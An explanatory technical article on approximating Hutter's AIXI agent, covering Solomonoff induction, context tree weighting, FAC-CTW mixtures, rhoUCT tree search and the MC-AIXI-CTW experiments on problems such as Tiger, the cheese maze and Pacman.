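# Approximating AIXI with tree search, learned world models and language models

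## What is AIXI, and what must an approximation replace?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that collects as much reward as it can in an environment it knows nothing about beforehand. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, predicts a sequence by weighing every program that could have produced it. Sequential decision theory picks the best action for an agent that already knows how likely each consequence is. The combination defines ideal behaviour for an agent with unlimited computing power, and no real computer can run it. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues used the definition as a blueprint for what they claimed was the first computationally feasible approximation.

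### The agent and its environment

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. In each cycle the agent chooses an action and the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. The *history* is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A *policy* maps every history to an action, and an *environment* maps every history and chosen action to probabilities for the next percept.

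Most reinforcement learning methods assume that a compact state summarizes everything relevant about the past. AIXI instead uses the whole history as the state, so every state occurs at most once in the agent's life (Hutter, 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*).

The *value* of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average over the next $m$ cycles, and $m$ is the *horizon*. In chess, with a reward only for winning, an agent with a horizon of one move sees no reward unless it can win on that move. An infinite horizon also causes problems. Hutter imagines an agent that earns $l$ days of paid holiday for every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of unpaid work. If it lives 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days of holiday. The longer it lives, the later it should stop working, and with an infinite horizon it works forever and never collects a reward. The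 usual remedies are a finite horizon or a discount on distant rewards, and both require someone to choose a time scale.

### Solomonoff's prior

If the agent knew the true environment, it would only need to compute the best policy. It doesn't, so it needs a prior probability for every environment it might be in. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace Solomonoff's answer to two old, conflicting principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff kept all the consistent theories and gave the simpler ones more weight.

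His theories are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program $q$ of $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore weighs about a thousandth, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

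$$M(x) = \sum_{q:\,U(q)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and that program contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the sum. For an agent, the programs instead take the agent's actions as input and return percepts.

### The AIXI equation

With indices set so that a horizon of $m$ covers exactly $m$ rewards, AIXI's action at time $t$ is

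$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m-1}}\sum_{o_{t+m-1}r_{t+m-1}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m-1}\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m-1})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m-1}r_{t+m-1}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. A possible future is a sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. For each one, the rightmost sum adds the weights of all programs that, given the past and future actions, output exactly the percepts the agent has received followed by the imagined ones. AIXI learns only by excluding programs whose output contradicts any part of the history.

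The square bracket holds the total reward of that future. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. The last sum averages over the final percept, the last maximum picks the best final action given everything before it, and these two steps repeat backwards to the present. The outermost operator returns the action with the highest result. The weights do not add up to one, but the missing normalizing constant is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice.

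Every program in the formula is deterministic, but AIXI can still handle random environments. Veness and colleagues note that an equivalent formula sums over probabilistic environments $\rho$, weighting each by $2^{-K(\rho)}$.

### Learning and planning

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. This definition has the same two parts as AIXI's equation. Learning happens in the mixture, and planning is the search for the optimal policy.

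A *mixture* is a weighted average of environment models. Before any experience, model $\rho$ has a prior weight $w_0^\rho$. After each percept $x_n$, Bayes' rule changes the weight:

$$w_n^\rho = w_{n-1}^\rho\,\frac{\rho(x_n\mid\text{history, action})}{\xi(x_n\mid\text{history, action})}$$

Here $\xi$ is the mixture's prediction, the average of the models' predictions under their current weights. A model gains weight when it assigned the actual percept a higher probability than the mixture did.

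The class of models in this recipe need not contain every program. Veness and colleagues adapt a theorem of Hutter's that holds for any countable class. The theorem bounds the expected sum, over all cycles, of the squared difference between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. If the true environment is in the class with prior weight $w$, this sum is at most $-\ln w$, however long the agent runs. If the class lacks the true environment but contains a close approximation, the bound grows by a measure of how much the two differ. For AIXI's own mixture the bound is $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $\mu$ is the true environment, so the sum is at most about 693 for an environment with a 1,000-bit description. A smaller mixture can therefore also predict well if it includes a model close to the true environment. The optimality theorems bear on the harder question of how much reward good prediction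 brings.

The planning half is *expectimax*, exact look-ahead that alternates the best action with the average over percepts. It has a compact recursive form. With $V^0=0$, the best achievable value from history $h$ with $m$ cycles to go is

$$V^m(h)=\max_a\sum_x \xi(x\mid h,a)\,\big[r+V^{m-1}(hax)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward in percept $x$. The history lengthens inside the recursion from $h$ to $hax$, and the mixture's weights change with it. The agent thus plans with the beliefs it would hold after each imagined percept.

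### An example with two levers

Suppose an agent faces two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent has two models of lever B: one in which it always gives 1, with weight 0.3, and one in which it always gives 0, with weight 0.7. After a single pull of B, the wrong model's weight falls to zero.

With one pull left, A is worth 0.5 and B only 0.3. With two pulls left, the agent could try B first. With probability 0.3 it wins 1 and pulls B again, for a total of 2. With probability 0.7 it wins nothing and returns to A, for a total of 0.5. The average is $0.3\times2+0.7\times0.5=0.95$, slightly less than the certain 1.0 from pulling A twice. With three pulls left, trying B first is better, with an average of $0.3\times3+0.7\times1.0=1.6$ against 1.5 for A.

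| Pulls left | Always A | B first, then the better lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 |

So the horizon alone can decide whether the agent explores. The mixture matters just as much. An agent that keeps only the likelier model, in which B gives no reward, expects to lose 0.5 by trying B at every horizon, so it never does. Only pulling B could correct the model, so the agent would never discover an error. With probability 0.3, the model is wrong and the agent forgoes 0.5 reward on every pull.

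An agent would get the same bad result if it kept both models but froze their weights while looking ahead. It would treat B as a lever worth 0.3 on every pull and stay with A. Trying B is valuable only because the agent can act on what it learns, so the search has to account for both the learning and the later choices.

AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It gathers information when the expected gain in later reward is greater than the reward it gives up to do so. Veness and colleagues say the same of any planner that searches with a mixture of models, provided that the model class contains the true environment and the planner has enough computing power.

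### Why neither half can run as written

The universal mixture is incomputable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short argument for this in the case of Solomonoff's prior, $M$. Suppose a program could compute $M$. Another program could then use it to write an endless string of bits, choosing each time a bit to which $M$ gives a probability of at most one half. $M$ would give the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$, which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. But the program that writes the string has a fixed length, so $M$ must give its output at least a fixed positive weight, which is a contradiction for large $t$.

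A computer can approach $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(q)}$ whenever some program $q$ has printed $x$. The total converges to $M(x)$, but a program that is still running might yet print $x$, and no general method can rule that out, so we can't tell how close the total is at any point.

Hutter described AIXI as a whole as asymptotically computable, meaning that some algorithm produces a series of actions that eventually settles on the right one, though extremely slowly and without any signal that it has done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this is false for the version with discounted rewards, an infinite horizon and the standard definition of value. One obstacle is ties, because it can be impossible to establish that two actions have exactly equal value. The other is that the standard definition of value conditions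 on the interaction going on forever. An agent avoids both problems, and is computable in the limit, if it accepts an action within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best and uses the recursive definition of value. AIXI can therefore be approximated in principle, but the result does not guarantee that this can be done quickly.

Planning fails for a more ordinary reason. Even with a perfect mixture supplied free of charge, expectimax has to examine every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon, and their number is

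$$(\text{actions}\times\text{percepts})^{m}.$$

The lever game has two actions and three possible rewards, which makes 216 sequences of actions and rewards at horizon 3 and about 3.7 quadrillion at horizon 20. For an agent that sees through a video camera, Hutter puts the number of possible action–percept pairs at around $2^{65536}$, which is too many to list even for a single step.

### AIXItl, the time-bounded version

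The mixture becomes computable if it admits only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. Hutter considered this restriction but found it inadequate, because the agent still has to search exhaustively and can be claimed superior only to other agents that do the same. In chess, those are brute-force players, which are very weak if they have to move in reasonable time.

Hutter's better construction, AIXItl, drops the explicit look-ahead. It chooses among complete policies, which are programs that output both an action and an estimate of their future reward. Because a program could be chosen for an inflated estimate, AIXItl first searches all possible proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. In every cycle, it runs each remaining program for $t$ steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter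 proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits that has such a proof, where "good" refers to the program's provably justified reward estimate.

AIXItl needs about $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle. A limit of 100 bits, roughly a dozen characters of text, admits about $10^{30}$ programs. AIXItl must also search for proofs about these programs, which takes time exponential in the length of the proofs, and the proofs are typically much longer than the programs. Programs that act well but cannot justify their actions in time lose out too. Hutter thought a direct implementation possible, at best, for toy environments. AIXItl shows that a computable agent can in principle match every rival within fixed limits, but it is not a practical way to build one.

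Later approximations gave up that kind of universality. Veness and colleagues kept the form of the equation but replaced both its mixture and its planner. The new mixture had to be quick to compute while keeping the preference for simple models and some of the generality, so they built it from context trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. The new planner had to find a good action with limited computation, so they sampled possible futures instead of listing them all. The gap to the ideal is still wide. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself to build a modern engine.

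## How can context trees stand in for all programs?

Veness and colleagues based their replacement for AIXI's incomputable mixture on *context tree weighting* (CTW), a data compression method that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens introduced in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (1995). CTW predicts a sequence of bits with a weighted average over a very large family of simple models. It computes this average exactly, so the only approximation on the learning side is the choice of family.

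An encoder needs about $\log_2(1/P)$ bits to store a sequence to which a predictor gave probability $P$, so better predictions make shorter files. Conversely, a good compressor implies a good estimate of the source's probabilities, as the Stanford Data Compression Class's *Context Tree Weighting* explains. Rathmanner and Hutter describe context tree weighting (CTW) as a way to approximate Solomonoff's prior.

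### From percepts to bits

CTW in its basic form handles only zeros and ones, so the agent writes every action, observation and reward as a fixed number of bits. In one of the test problems that Veness and colleagues used, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The mouse's four possible moves take two bits. Its observation takes four bits, one for each neighbouring cell, with 1 for a wall and 0 for a free cell. The rewards are −10 for hitting a wall, −1 for an ordinary move and 10 for finding the cheese. Adding 10 turns them into 0, 9 and 20, which fit in five bits.

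One cycle therefore adds 11 bits to the history, nine of them from the percept. The agent finds the probability of a whole percept by predicting its bits one at a time, each given the bits before it, and multiplying the probabilities.

### Prediction suffix trees

The models in the family are *prediction suffix trees*. Such a tree gives the probability that the next bit is 1, based on the most recent bits, and the number of bits it uses depends on what those bits are. Willems and colleagues give an example with three cases:

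- If the last bit was 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1.
- If the last two bits were 10, the probability is 0.3.
- If the last two bits were 00, it is 0.5.

This model can be drawn as a tree whose root splits on the last bit. The branch for 1 ends in a leaf, while the branch for 0 splits again on the second-to-last bit. Each leaf corresponds to a *context*, here 1, 10 or 00, and every history of two or more bits ends in exactly one of these contexts.

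The variable length saves parameters. A table with an entry for every combination of the last $d$ bits has $2^d$ entries, many of which may be redundant. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three symbols and a memory of five steps, where the full table needs 486 parameters but a tree with 13 leaves describes the same process with 26. If a process needs the full table, a tree with every branch at maximum length can supply it. The trees of depth up to $D$ therefore cover every process in which the next bit depends only on the last $D$ bits.

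The agent knows neither the shape of the right tree nor the probabilities at its leaves. CTW learns both.

### Estimating the probability at a leaf

Suppose that a context has occurred several times and that $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed it. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, or *KT estimator*, predicts that the next bit in this context is 1 with probability

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

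With no data, the estimate is 1/2. After a single 1 it is 3/4, and after three ones it is 7/8. The estimate never reaches 0 or 1, so a surprising bit lowers a tree's weight without eliminating the tree, whereas AIXI discards a deterministic program at its first error.

The formula comes from Bayesian averaging over $\theta$, the unknown probability of a 1, starting from a prior on the interval from 0 to 1 proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$. This prior favours values near 0 and 1, which suits contexts that almost determine the next bit.

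Multiplying the successive predictions gives the probability of all the bits that followed the context:

$$k(a,b)=\frac{\big[\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32\cdots(a-\tfrac12)\big]\big[\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32\cdots(b-\tfrac12)\big]}{(a+b)!}$$

An empty bracket counts as 1. The order of the bits does not matter, so the counts of zeros and ones summarize all the bits seen in a context. Willems and colleagues prove that learning $\theta$ this way adds at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits to the code length of $n$ bits, compared with using the best fixed value chosen in hindsight. This bound is about six bits when $n$ is 1,000.

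Each bit of the sequence falls into exactly one leaf, so the probability of the whole sequence under a tree of known shape is the product of $k(a,b)$ over the tree's leaves.

### A prior that favours small trees

AIXI weights a program by its length. CTW does the same with trees, using a simple code for their shapes. Starting at the root, the code has a 1 for every node that branches and a 0 for every leaf. Leaves at the maximum depth $D$ need no symbol, because the tree cannot branch there anyway. The three-leaf tree above has the code 10100 if $D=3$ and 101 if $D=2$. With $\Gamma_D(M)$ for the length of the code of tree $M$, the prior weight is

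$$2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}.$$

For $D=2$ there are five trees. The tree with only a root has a one-bit code and weight 1/2. The other four have three-bit codes and weight 1/8 each, so the weights add up to one.

A tree's code length is a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. At $D=2$, the code for the full tree with four leaves is no longer than the code for the tree with two, because leaves at the maximum depth add no bits. When all the leaves are well short of that depth, the prior clearly favors small trees. A tree with $n$ leaves then takes $2n-1$ bits to encode, so each extra leaf divides its prior weight by four. Other priors would work too. Willems and colleagues show how to give all trees equal weight, and Kontoyiannis and colleagues let the user set the strength of the penalty on larger trees with a single parameter.

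### Summing over every tree at once

The number of possible trees grows very fast with depth. A tree is either a single root or a root with two smaller trees below it, so each extra level squares the number of trees and adds one. The counts for depths 0 to 4 are 1, 2, 5, 26 and 677. At depth 8 there are about $2\times10^{45}$ trees. At depth 96, which Veness and colleagues used in most of their tests, the count has about $10^{28}$ digits.

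CTW avoids listing them by storing a single *context tree*, the complete binary tree of depth $D$. Every prediction suffix tree in the family is a pruned version of it. Each node $s$ keeps the counts of zeros and ones that have followed context $s$, along with the KT probability $k_s$ of those bits. It also has a weighted probability $P_s$:

$$P_s=\begin{cases}k_s & \text{if } s \text{ is at depth } D\\[2pt] \tfrac12\,k_s+\tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

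The children $0s$ and $1s$ extend the context $s$ by one earlier bit. One half of the formula covers trees that stop at this node and use one estimate, and the other covers trees that branch and use a separate model on each side.

Writing out the case $D=2$ shows that the value at the root is the full mixture. With $k$ for the estimate at the root,

$$P=\tfrac12k+\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12k_0+\tfrac12k_{00}k_{10}\big)\big(\tfrac12k_1+\tfrac12k_{01}k_{11}\big)$$

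$$=\tfrac12k+\tfrac18k_0k_1+\tfrac18k_0k_{01}k_{11}+\tfrac18k_{00}k_{10}k_1+\tfrac18k_{00}k_{10}k_{01}k_{11}.$$

The second line has one term for each of the five trees, equal to the tree's prior weight times the probability it assigns to the sequence. Willems and colleagues prove by induction that the same holds at any depth.

CTW saves computation by using the distributive law. Multiplying out two brackets with a thousand terms each gives a million terms, but adding up each bracket first takes about two thousand additions and one multiplication. The choice of subtree on one side of a branch is independent of the choice on the other, so CTW can add up each side separately and multiply the two sums.

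Updating also takes little computation. A new bit changes the counts only at nodes whose context matches the most recent bits, and these nodes form a single path from the root down to depth $D$. The algorithm updates the $D+1$ nodes on this path from the bottom up and reuses the stored values of the branches beside it. At depth 96, it updates 97 nodes per bit, whereas summing over the trees directly would take time that grows as $2^{2^D}$. Each bit creates at most $D+1$ new nodes, so memory use is modest too.

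To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the algorithm takes the root's weighted probability for the sequence with a 1 added and divides it by the root's weighted probability for the sequence so far.

### An example with alternating bits

Suppose $D=1$, the starting context is 0, and the bits that follow are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The family has only two trees, each with prior weight 1/2. One is the root alone, which treats all bits alike, and the other splits on the previous bit.

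The root has counted three zeros and three ones, which gives it the KT probability

$$k(3,3)=\frac{\big(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32\cdot\tfrac52\big)^2}{6!}=\frac{5}{1024}.$$

After a 0, the next bit was 1 all three times, so the node for context 0 has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac56=\tfrac5{16}$. After a 1, the next bit was always 0, and the node for context 1 has the same value. The weighted probability at the root is

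$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5}{1024}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5}{16}\cdot\tfrac{5}{16}=\tfrac{5}{2048}+\tfrac{100}{2048}=\tfrac{105}{2048}.$$

The split tree contributes 100 of the 105 parts, so its posterior weight is 100/105, or about 95%. The last bit was 0. In this context the split tree predicts a 1 with probability 7/8, while the root alone predicts 1/2. The mixture's prediction is

$$\tfrac{100}{105}\cdot\tfrac78+\tfrac{5}{105}\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac67.$$

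The table follows the learning bit by bit.

| Bits seen | Weight of the split tree | Probability given to the bit that continues the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

After one bit, the mixture gives the wrong next bit the higher probability, because the root has recorded only a single 1 and predicts another, while the split tree has no data yet for its new context. From the second bit on, the split tree gains weight at every step.

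The root alone would need 7.7 bits to encode these six bits, more than storing them uncompressed. The split tree would need 3.4 bits, and the mixture needs 4.3. Not knowing the right tree in advance adds 0.9 bits, just under the one bit needed to encode the tree itself.

### Conditioning on actions

A compressor has to predict every bit of a file, but an agent chooses its own actions and doesn't need to predict them. If the context trees also had to predict action bits, a tree could gain weight in the mixture by predicting the agent's habits, even if it described the environment poorly.

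Veness and colleagues solve this with a small change to the algorithm. When the agent acts, it appends the action's bits to the history without updating any counts. It then predicts the percept's bits, updating the counts after each one. Actions appear in contexts and influence predictions, but never affect the weights directly. The root's value is then a mixture of probabilities for the percepts *given* the actions, as the definition of an environment requires.

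Suppose the action is one bit, which selects lever A or lever B, and the percept is a single reward bit. With $D=1$, the context of each reward is the lever the agent has just pulled, and the split tree keeps separate counts for the two levers. If A has given a reward on all three pulls and the agent has never tried B, this tree predicts a reward with probability 7/8 from A and 1/2 from B. To simulate the result of an action, the agent appends that action to its history and draws the percept's bits one by one from the predicted probabilities.

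### One tree for each percept bit

The agent in Veness, Ng and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) used a single context tree for all percept bits, which can mix up bits with different meanings. In the cheese maze, a wall bit and a reward bit share a leaf and its counts if they follow the same recent bits. A deep tree may be able to use earlier bits to tell them apart, but only if the encoding allows it.

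One remedy would be to treat each whole percept as a single symbol. The KT estimator extends to an alphabet $A$ of any size. *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026) uses a form that gives a symbol seen $b$ times among $n$ the probability $(b+\tfrac12)/(n+|A|/2)$. This estimator learns very slowly when the alphabet is large. In the agent's version of Pacman, a percept has 24 bits, which allows about 16.8 million symbols. If the same percept followed a context a thousand times in a row, the estimator would still give it a probability of only about 0.01% the next time. Veness and colleagues object that this approach also discards the structure within each percept.

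*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* uses factored action-conditional CTW, or *FAC-CTW*, which has one context tree per percept bit, so nine trees in the cheese maze. Each tree keeps counts only for its own bit, but its contexts can include anything that came before, even earlier bits of the same percept. The $i$-th tree has depth $D+i-1$, so that all the trees can use the same stretch of history before the current percept.

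The prior weight of a combination of trees is the product of their individual weights. By the distributive law again, the mixture over all combinations equals the product of the separate mixtures, so the agent can update each tree separately. For Pacman, with 24 trees of depth 96 to 119, the agent updates about 2,600 nodes per percept. This number does not grow with the length of the history, and the mixture remains exact.

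### The action equation beside AIXI's

The resulting mixture can go straight into AIXI's equation. With $x$ for percepts, AIXI in its form for probabilistic environments chooses

$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m-1}}\sum_{x_{t+m-1}}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+m-1}r_i\Big]\sum_{\rho\in\mathcal M_U}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:t+m-1}\mid a_{1:t+m-1}),$$

where $\mathcal M_U$ is the class that contains all computable environments. An agent that planned exhaustively with FAC-CTW would choose

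$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m-1}}\sum_{x_{t+m-1}}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+m-1}r_i\Big]\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,\Pr(x_{1:t+m-1}\mid M,a_{1:t+m-1}).$$

Here $M$ runs over all combinations of one tree per percept bit, and $\Gamma(M)$ is the total length of their codes. Only the class of models and the measure of their complexity have changed; the alternating maxima and sums and the total reward in the bracket are the same.

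Kolmogorov complexity and the code length of a context tree look alike in the equations, but they depend on different kinds of regularity. Any computable regularity in an environment can lower its Kolmogorov complexity. A tree's code length depends only on the tree's shape, so it falls only when shorter contexts are enough. A tree whose million leaves follow one simple rule has the same code length as a tree of the same shape with a million unrelated probabilities.

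### What the trees cannot represent

The depth limit is the most obvious restriction. Each tree predicts from the counts for the current context, so the agent cannot use information from before that context to identify its current situation. The table converts the depths that Veness and colleagues used into cycles of interaction.

| Test problem | Bits per cycle | Depth $D$ | Cycles of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
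| 4×4 grid | 4 | 96 | 24 |
| Cheese maze | 11 | 96 | 8.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 8 | 42 | 5.3 |
| Pacman | 26 | 96 | 3.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 64 | 2.6 |

A short memory matters little in tic-tac-toe, where every observation shows the whole board. In Pacman, the agent observes only the walls next to it, ghosts and food in its line of sight, and whether food is close enough to smell. A junction it passed five moves ago is no longer in the context, so no tree in the family can combine these observations into a map of the maze.

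Context trees fail at counting for the same reason. Suppose a button gives a reward on every 50th press, and the action, observation and reward take one bit each. A 96-bit context then covers the last 32 presses. From the 33rd press after a reward to the 50th, the context is always the same, so the best a tree can do is give each of these 18 presses a 1-in-18 chance of reward. A program with a counter would predict the reward exactly, and changing 50 to 5,000 would barely lengthen the program.

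Greater depth would solve the button problem, and it is computationally practical. Kontoyiannis and colleagues analysed recordings of nerve activity with about four million samples, using depths of up to 1,500. Willems and colleagues mention a version with no depth limit. The harder problem is that a suffix tree has to branch on recent bits in order, without skipping any.

Suppose a reward bit copies the bit 20 places earlier and the bits in between are random. A program for this rule is a few instructions long. A suffix tree has to branch on all 19 irrelevant bits before it reaches the relevant one, so it has $2^{20}$ leaves, or about a million. The tree's code is over a million bits long, so its prior weight is below $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The agent also has to learn each leaf separately, because experience in one context does not change the estimates in another. The family includes this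 environment whenever $D$ is at least 20, but the agent would need an impractical amount of experience to learn it.

Images combine these difficulties. A black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 bits, so FAC-CTW would need 4,096 trees. In row-by-row order, the pixel directly above the current one is 64 places back. Since the trees do not share counts, an agent that had learned to predict a shape in one corner would have to learn it again in another. Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or audio.

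They also pointed out that the recursion would still work if the branches tested other yes-or-no features of the history instead of its most recent bits. A tree could then branch directly on the bit 20 places back, and two leaves would be enough.

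## How does tree search choose actions, and how well did the agent perform?

Context trees make the agent's mixture computable, but they don't reduce the number of futures a planner must consider. In Pacman, with four actions and 24-bit percepts, exhaustive planning over four moves would cover up to $2^{104}$ futures, or about $2\times10^{31}$. The agent of Veness and colleagues simulated only 500 per decision while it was learning. It chose them using *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a family of planning methods that sample possible futures and focus mostly on the actions that look best so far.

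The tree search algorithm, *ρUCT*, generalizes the UCT algorithm that Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. It searches over histories instead of states and takes its percepts from an environment model ρ. Since a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model, the context trees can serve as ρ. The resulting agent is called MC-AIXI-CTW.

### How a simulation works

The search tree has two kinds of node, which correspond to the maxima and sums in AIXI's equation. At a *decision node* the agent chooses an action, and at a *chance node* the environment returns a percept. Each node represents a history. It stores the number of simulations that have passed through it and the average reward they collected from there to the horizon.

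The search begins with a single decision node for the present history. Each simulation then takes four steps:

1. It follows the existing tree downwards, choosing actions by the formula below and drawing percepts from the model.
2. When the model produces a percept that is new at that point, the search adds a decision node for it.
3. From the new node, a *rollout* continues to the horizon with random actions and with percepts from the model.
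4. The search adds up the rewards and updates the average and the count at every node on the path.

The search can stop after any number of simulations. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the root. In the next cycle, it can reuse the part of the tree below the action it took and the percept it received.

The formula in the first step has to balance two aims. The search should return to good actions, but it should also retry actions that may have looked bad by chance. At a decision node with history $h$ and $m$ steps to go, ρUCT picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

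$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward after action $a$, and $T$ counts visits. The smallest and largest possible rewards are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the first term rescales the average to a range of length one. The second term is a bonus for actions with few visits, and the search always tries unvisited actions first.

Suppose 100 simulations have reached a node. Ninety of them took action A, with a scaled average of 0.6, and ten took action B, with 0.5. The bonus is about $0.23C$ for A and $0.68C$ for B. If $C$ is 0.5, B scores 0.84 and A scores 0.71, so the next simulation takes B. If $C$ is 0.1, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.57, so it takes A. Low values of $C$ produce deep, narrow trees, and high values produce shallow, bushy ones.

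Expectimax takes the value of the best action at each decision node, whereas ρUCT averages over every action it has tried there, including the poor ones, so its early estimates are too low. As the formula allocates a growing share of the simulations to the best action, the average rises, and with unlimited simulations it converges to the expectimax value.

### Updating the mixture and restoring it

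The agent has to learn inside a simulated future just as it would in a real one. In the two-lever example, an agent that kept its weights fixed while simulating the future never found a reason to try lever B.

ρUCT therefore enters each simulated percept into the context trees as though it had happened. At the end of a simulation the trees contain counts from $m$ cycles that never took place, and the agent has to remove them before it starts the next simulation. Copying the trees every time would be slow, and rebuilding them from the history would take longer the older the agent became. Veness and colleagues go back through the simulated bits in reverse order and undo each update, which is quick because a bit affects only one path in one tree.

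In Pacman, each percept requires about 2,600 node updates, so a decision that runs 500 simulations of four moves each takes about 5.2 million updates and as many reversals.

### The Tiger problem

Tiger is a standard exercise in planning with incomplete information. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. In the version taught at MIT (2025), both arrangements are equally likely at the start. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the door with the gold and −100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. This example assumes the agent knows these rules, so only the tiger's position is uncertain.

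If the tiger is behind a given door with probability $p$, opening that door is worth

$$10(1-p)-100p=10-110p.$$

This is more than −1, the value of listening, only if $p$ is below 0.1, a threshold that *POMDP Example* also derives. At the start $p$ is 0.5, and opening either door is worth −45. After one sound from the left, the tiger is behind the right door with probability 0.15, so opening the right door is worth −6.5. After two sounds from the left, the probability is

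$$p=\frac{0.15^2}{0.15^2+0.85^2}=\frac{0.0225}{0.745}\approx0.03,$$

and opening the right door is worth about +6.7.

An agent with three steps left should listen twice. If both sounds come from the same door, which happens with probability 0.745, it should open the other door. Otherwise it should listen a third time. The expected total is $-2+0.745\times6.68-0.255\times1\approx2.7$.

| Steps left | Best plan | Expected total |
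|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listen | −1 |
| 2 | Listen twice | −2 |
| 3 | Listen twice, then open a door if the sounds agree | +2.7 |

In Tiger, a plan that includes opening a door is worthwhile at the start only with a horizon of at least 3. But an agent that replans every cycle can play well with a horizon of 1. It listens at first because that is the least bad action, and after two agreeing sounds, opening a door is the best single action. Tiger therefore requires an agent to keep track of evidence but hardly tests whether it can plan ahead.

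### Experiments on nine problems

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW on nine problems, including Tiger, the cheese maze and Pacman, without giving it the rules. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts on a chair and can hear the tiger only while seated, but it must stand up before it can open a door. Finding the gold earns a reward of 30. The one-dimensional maze and the 4×4 grid each have a rewarding cell, and the agent's observations contain no information about its location.

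The other three were games. In tic-tac-toe the opponent moves at random. In biased rock–paper–scissors the opponent also plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. In Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, the opponent follows an equilibrium strategy.

Each agent first learned using a policy that included random exploration. The experimenters then switched off exploration and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows how much experience and search MC-AIXI-CTW needed to play near-optimally on a workstation with eight processor cores. The last column shows its score when a simpler planner replaced ρUCT.

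| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Reward per cycle | Reward with one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
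| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock–paper–scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

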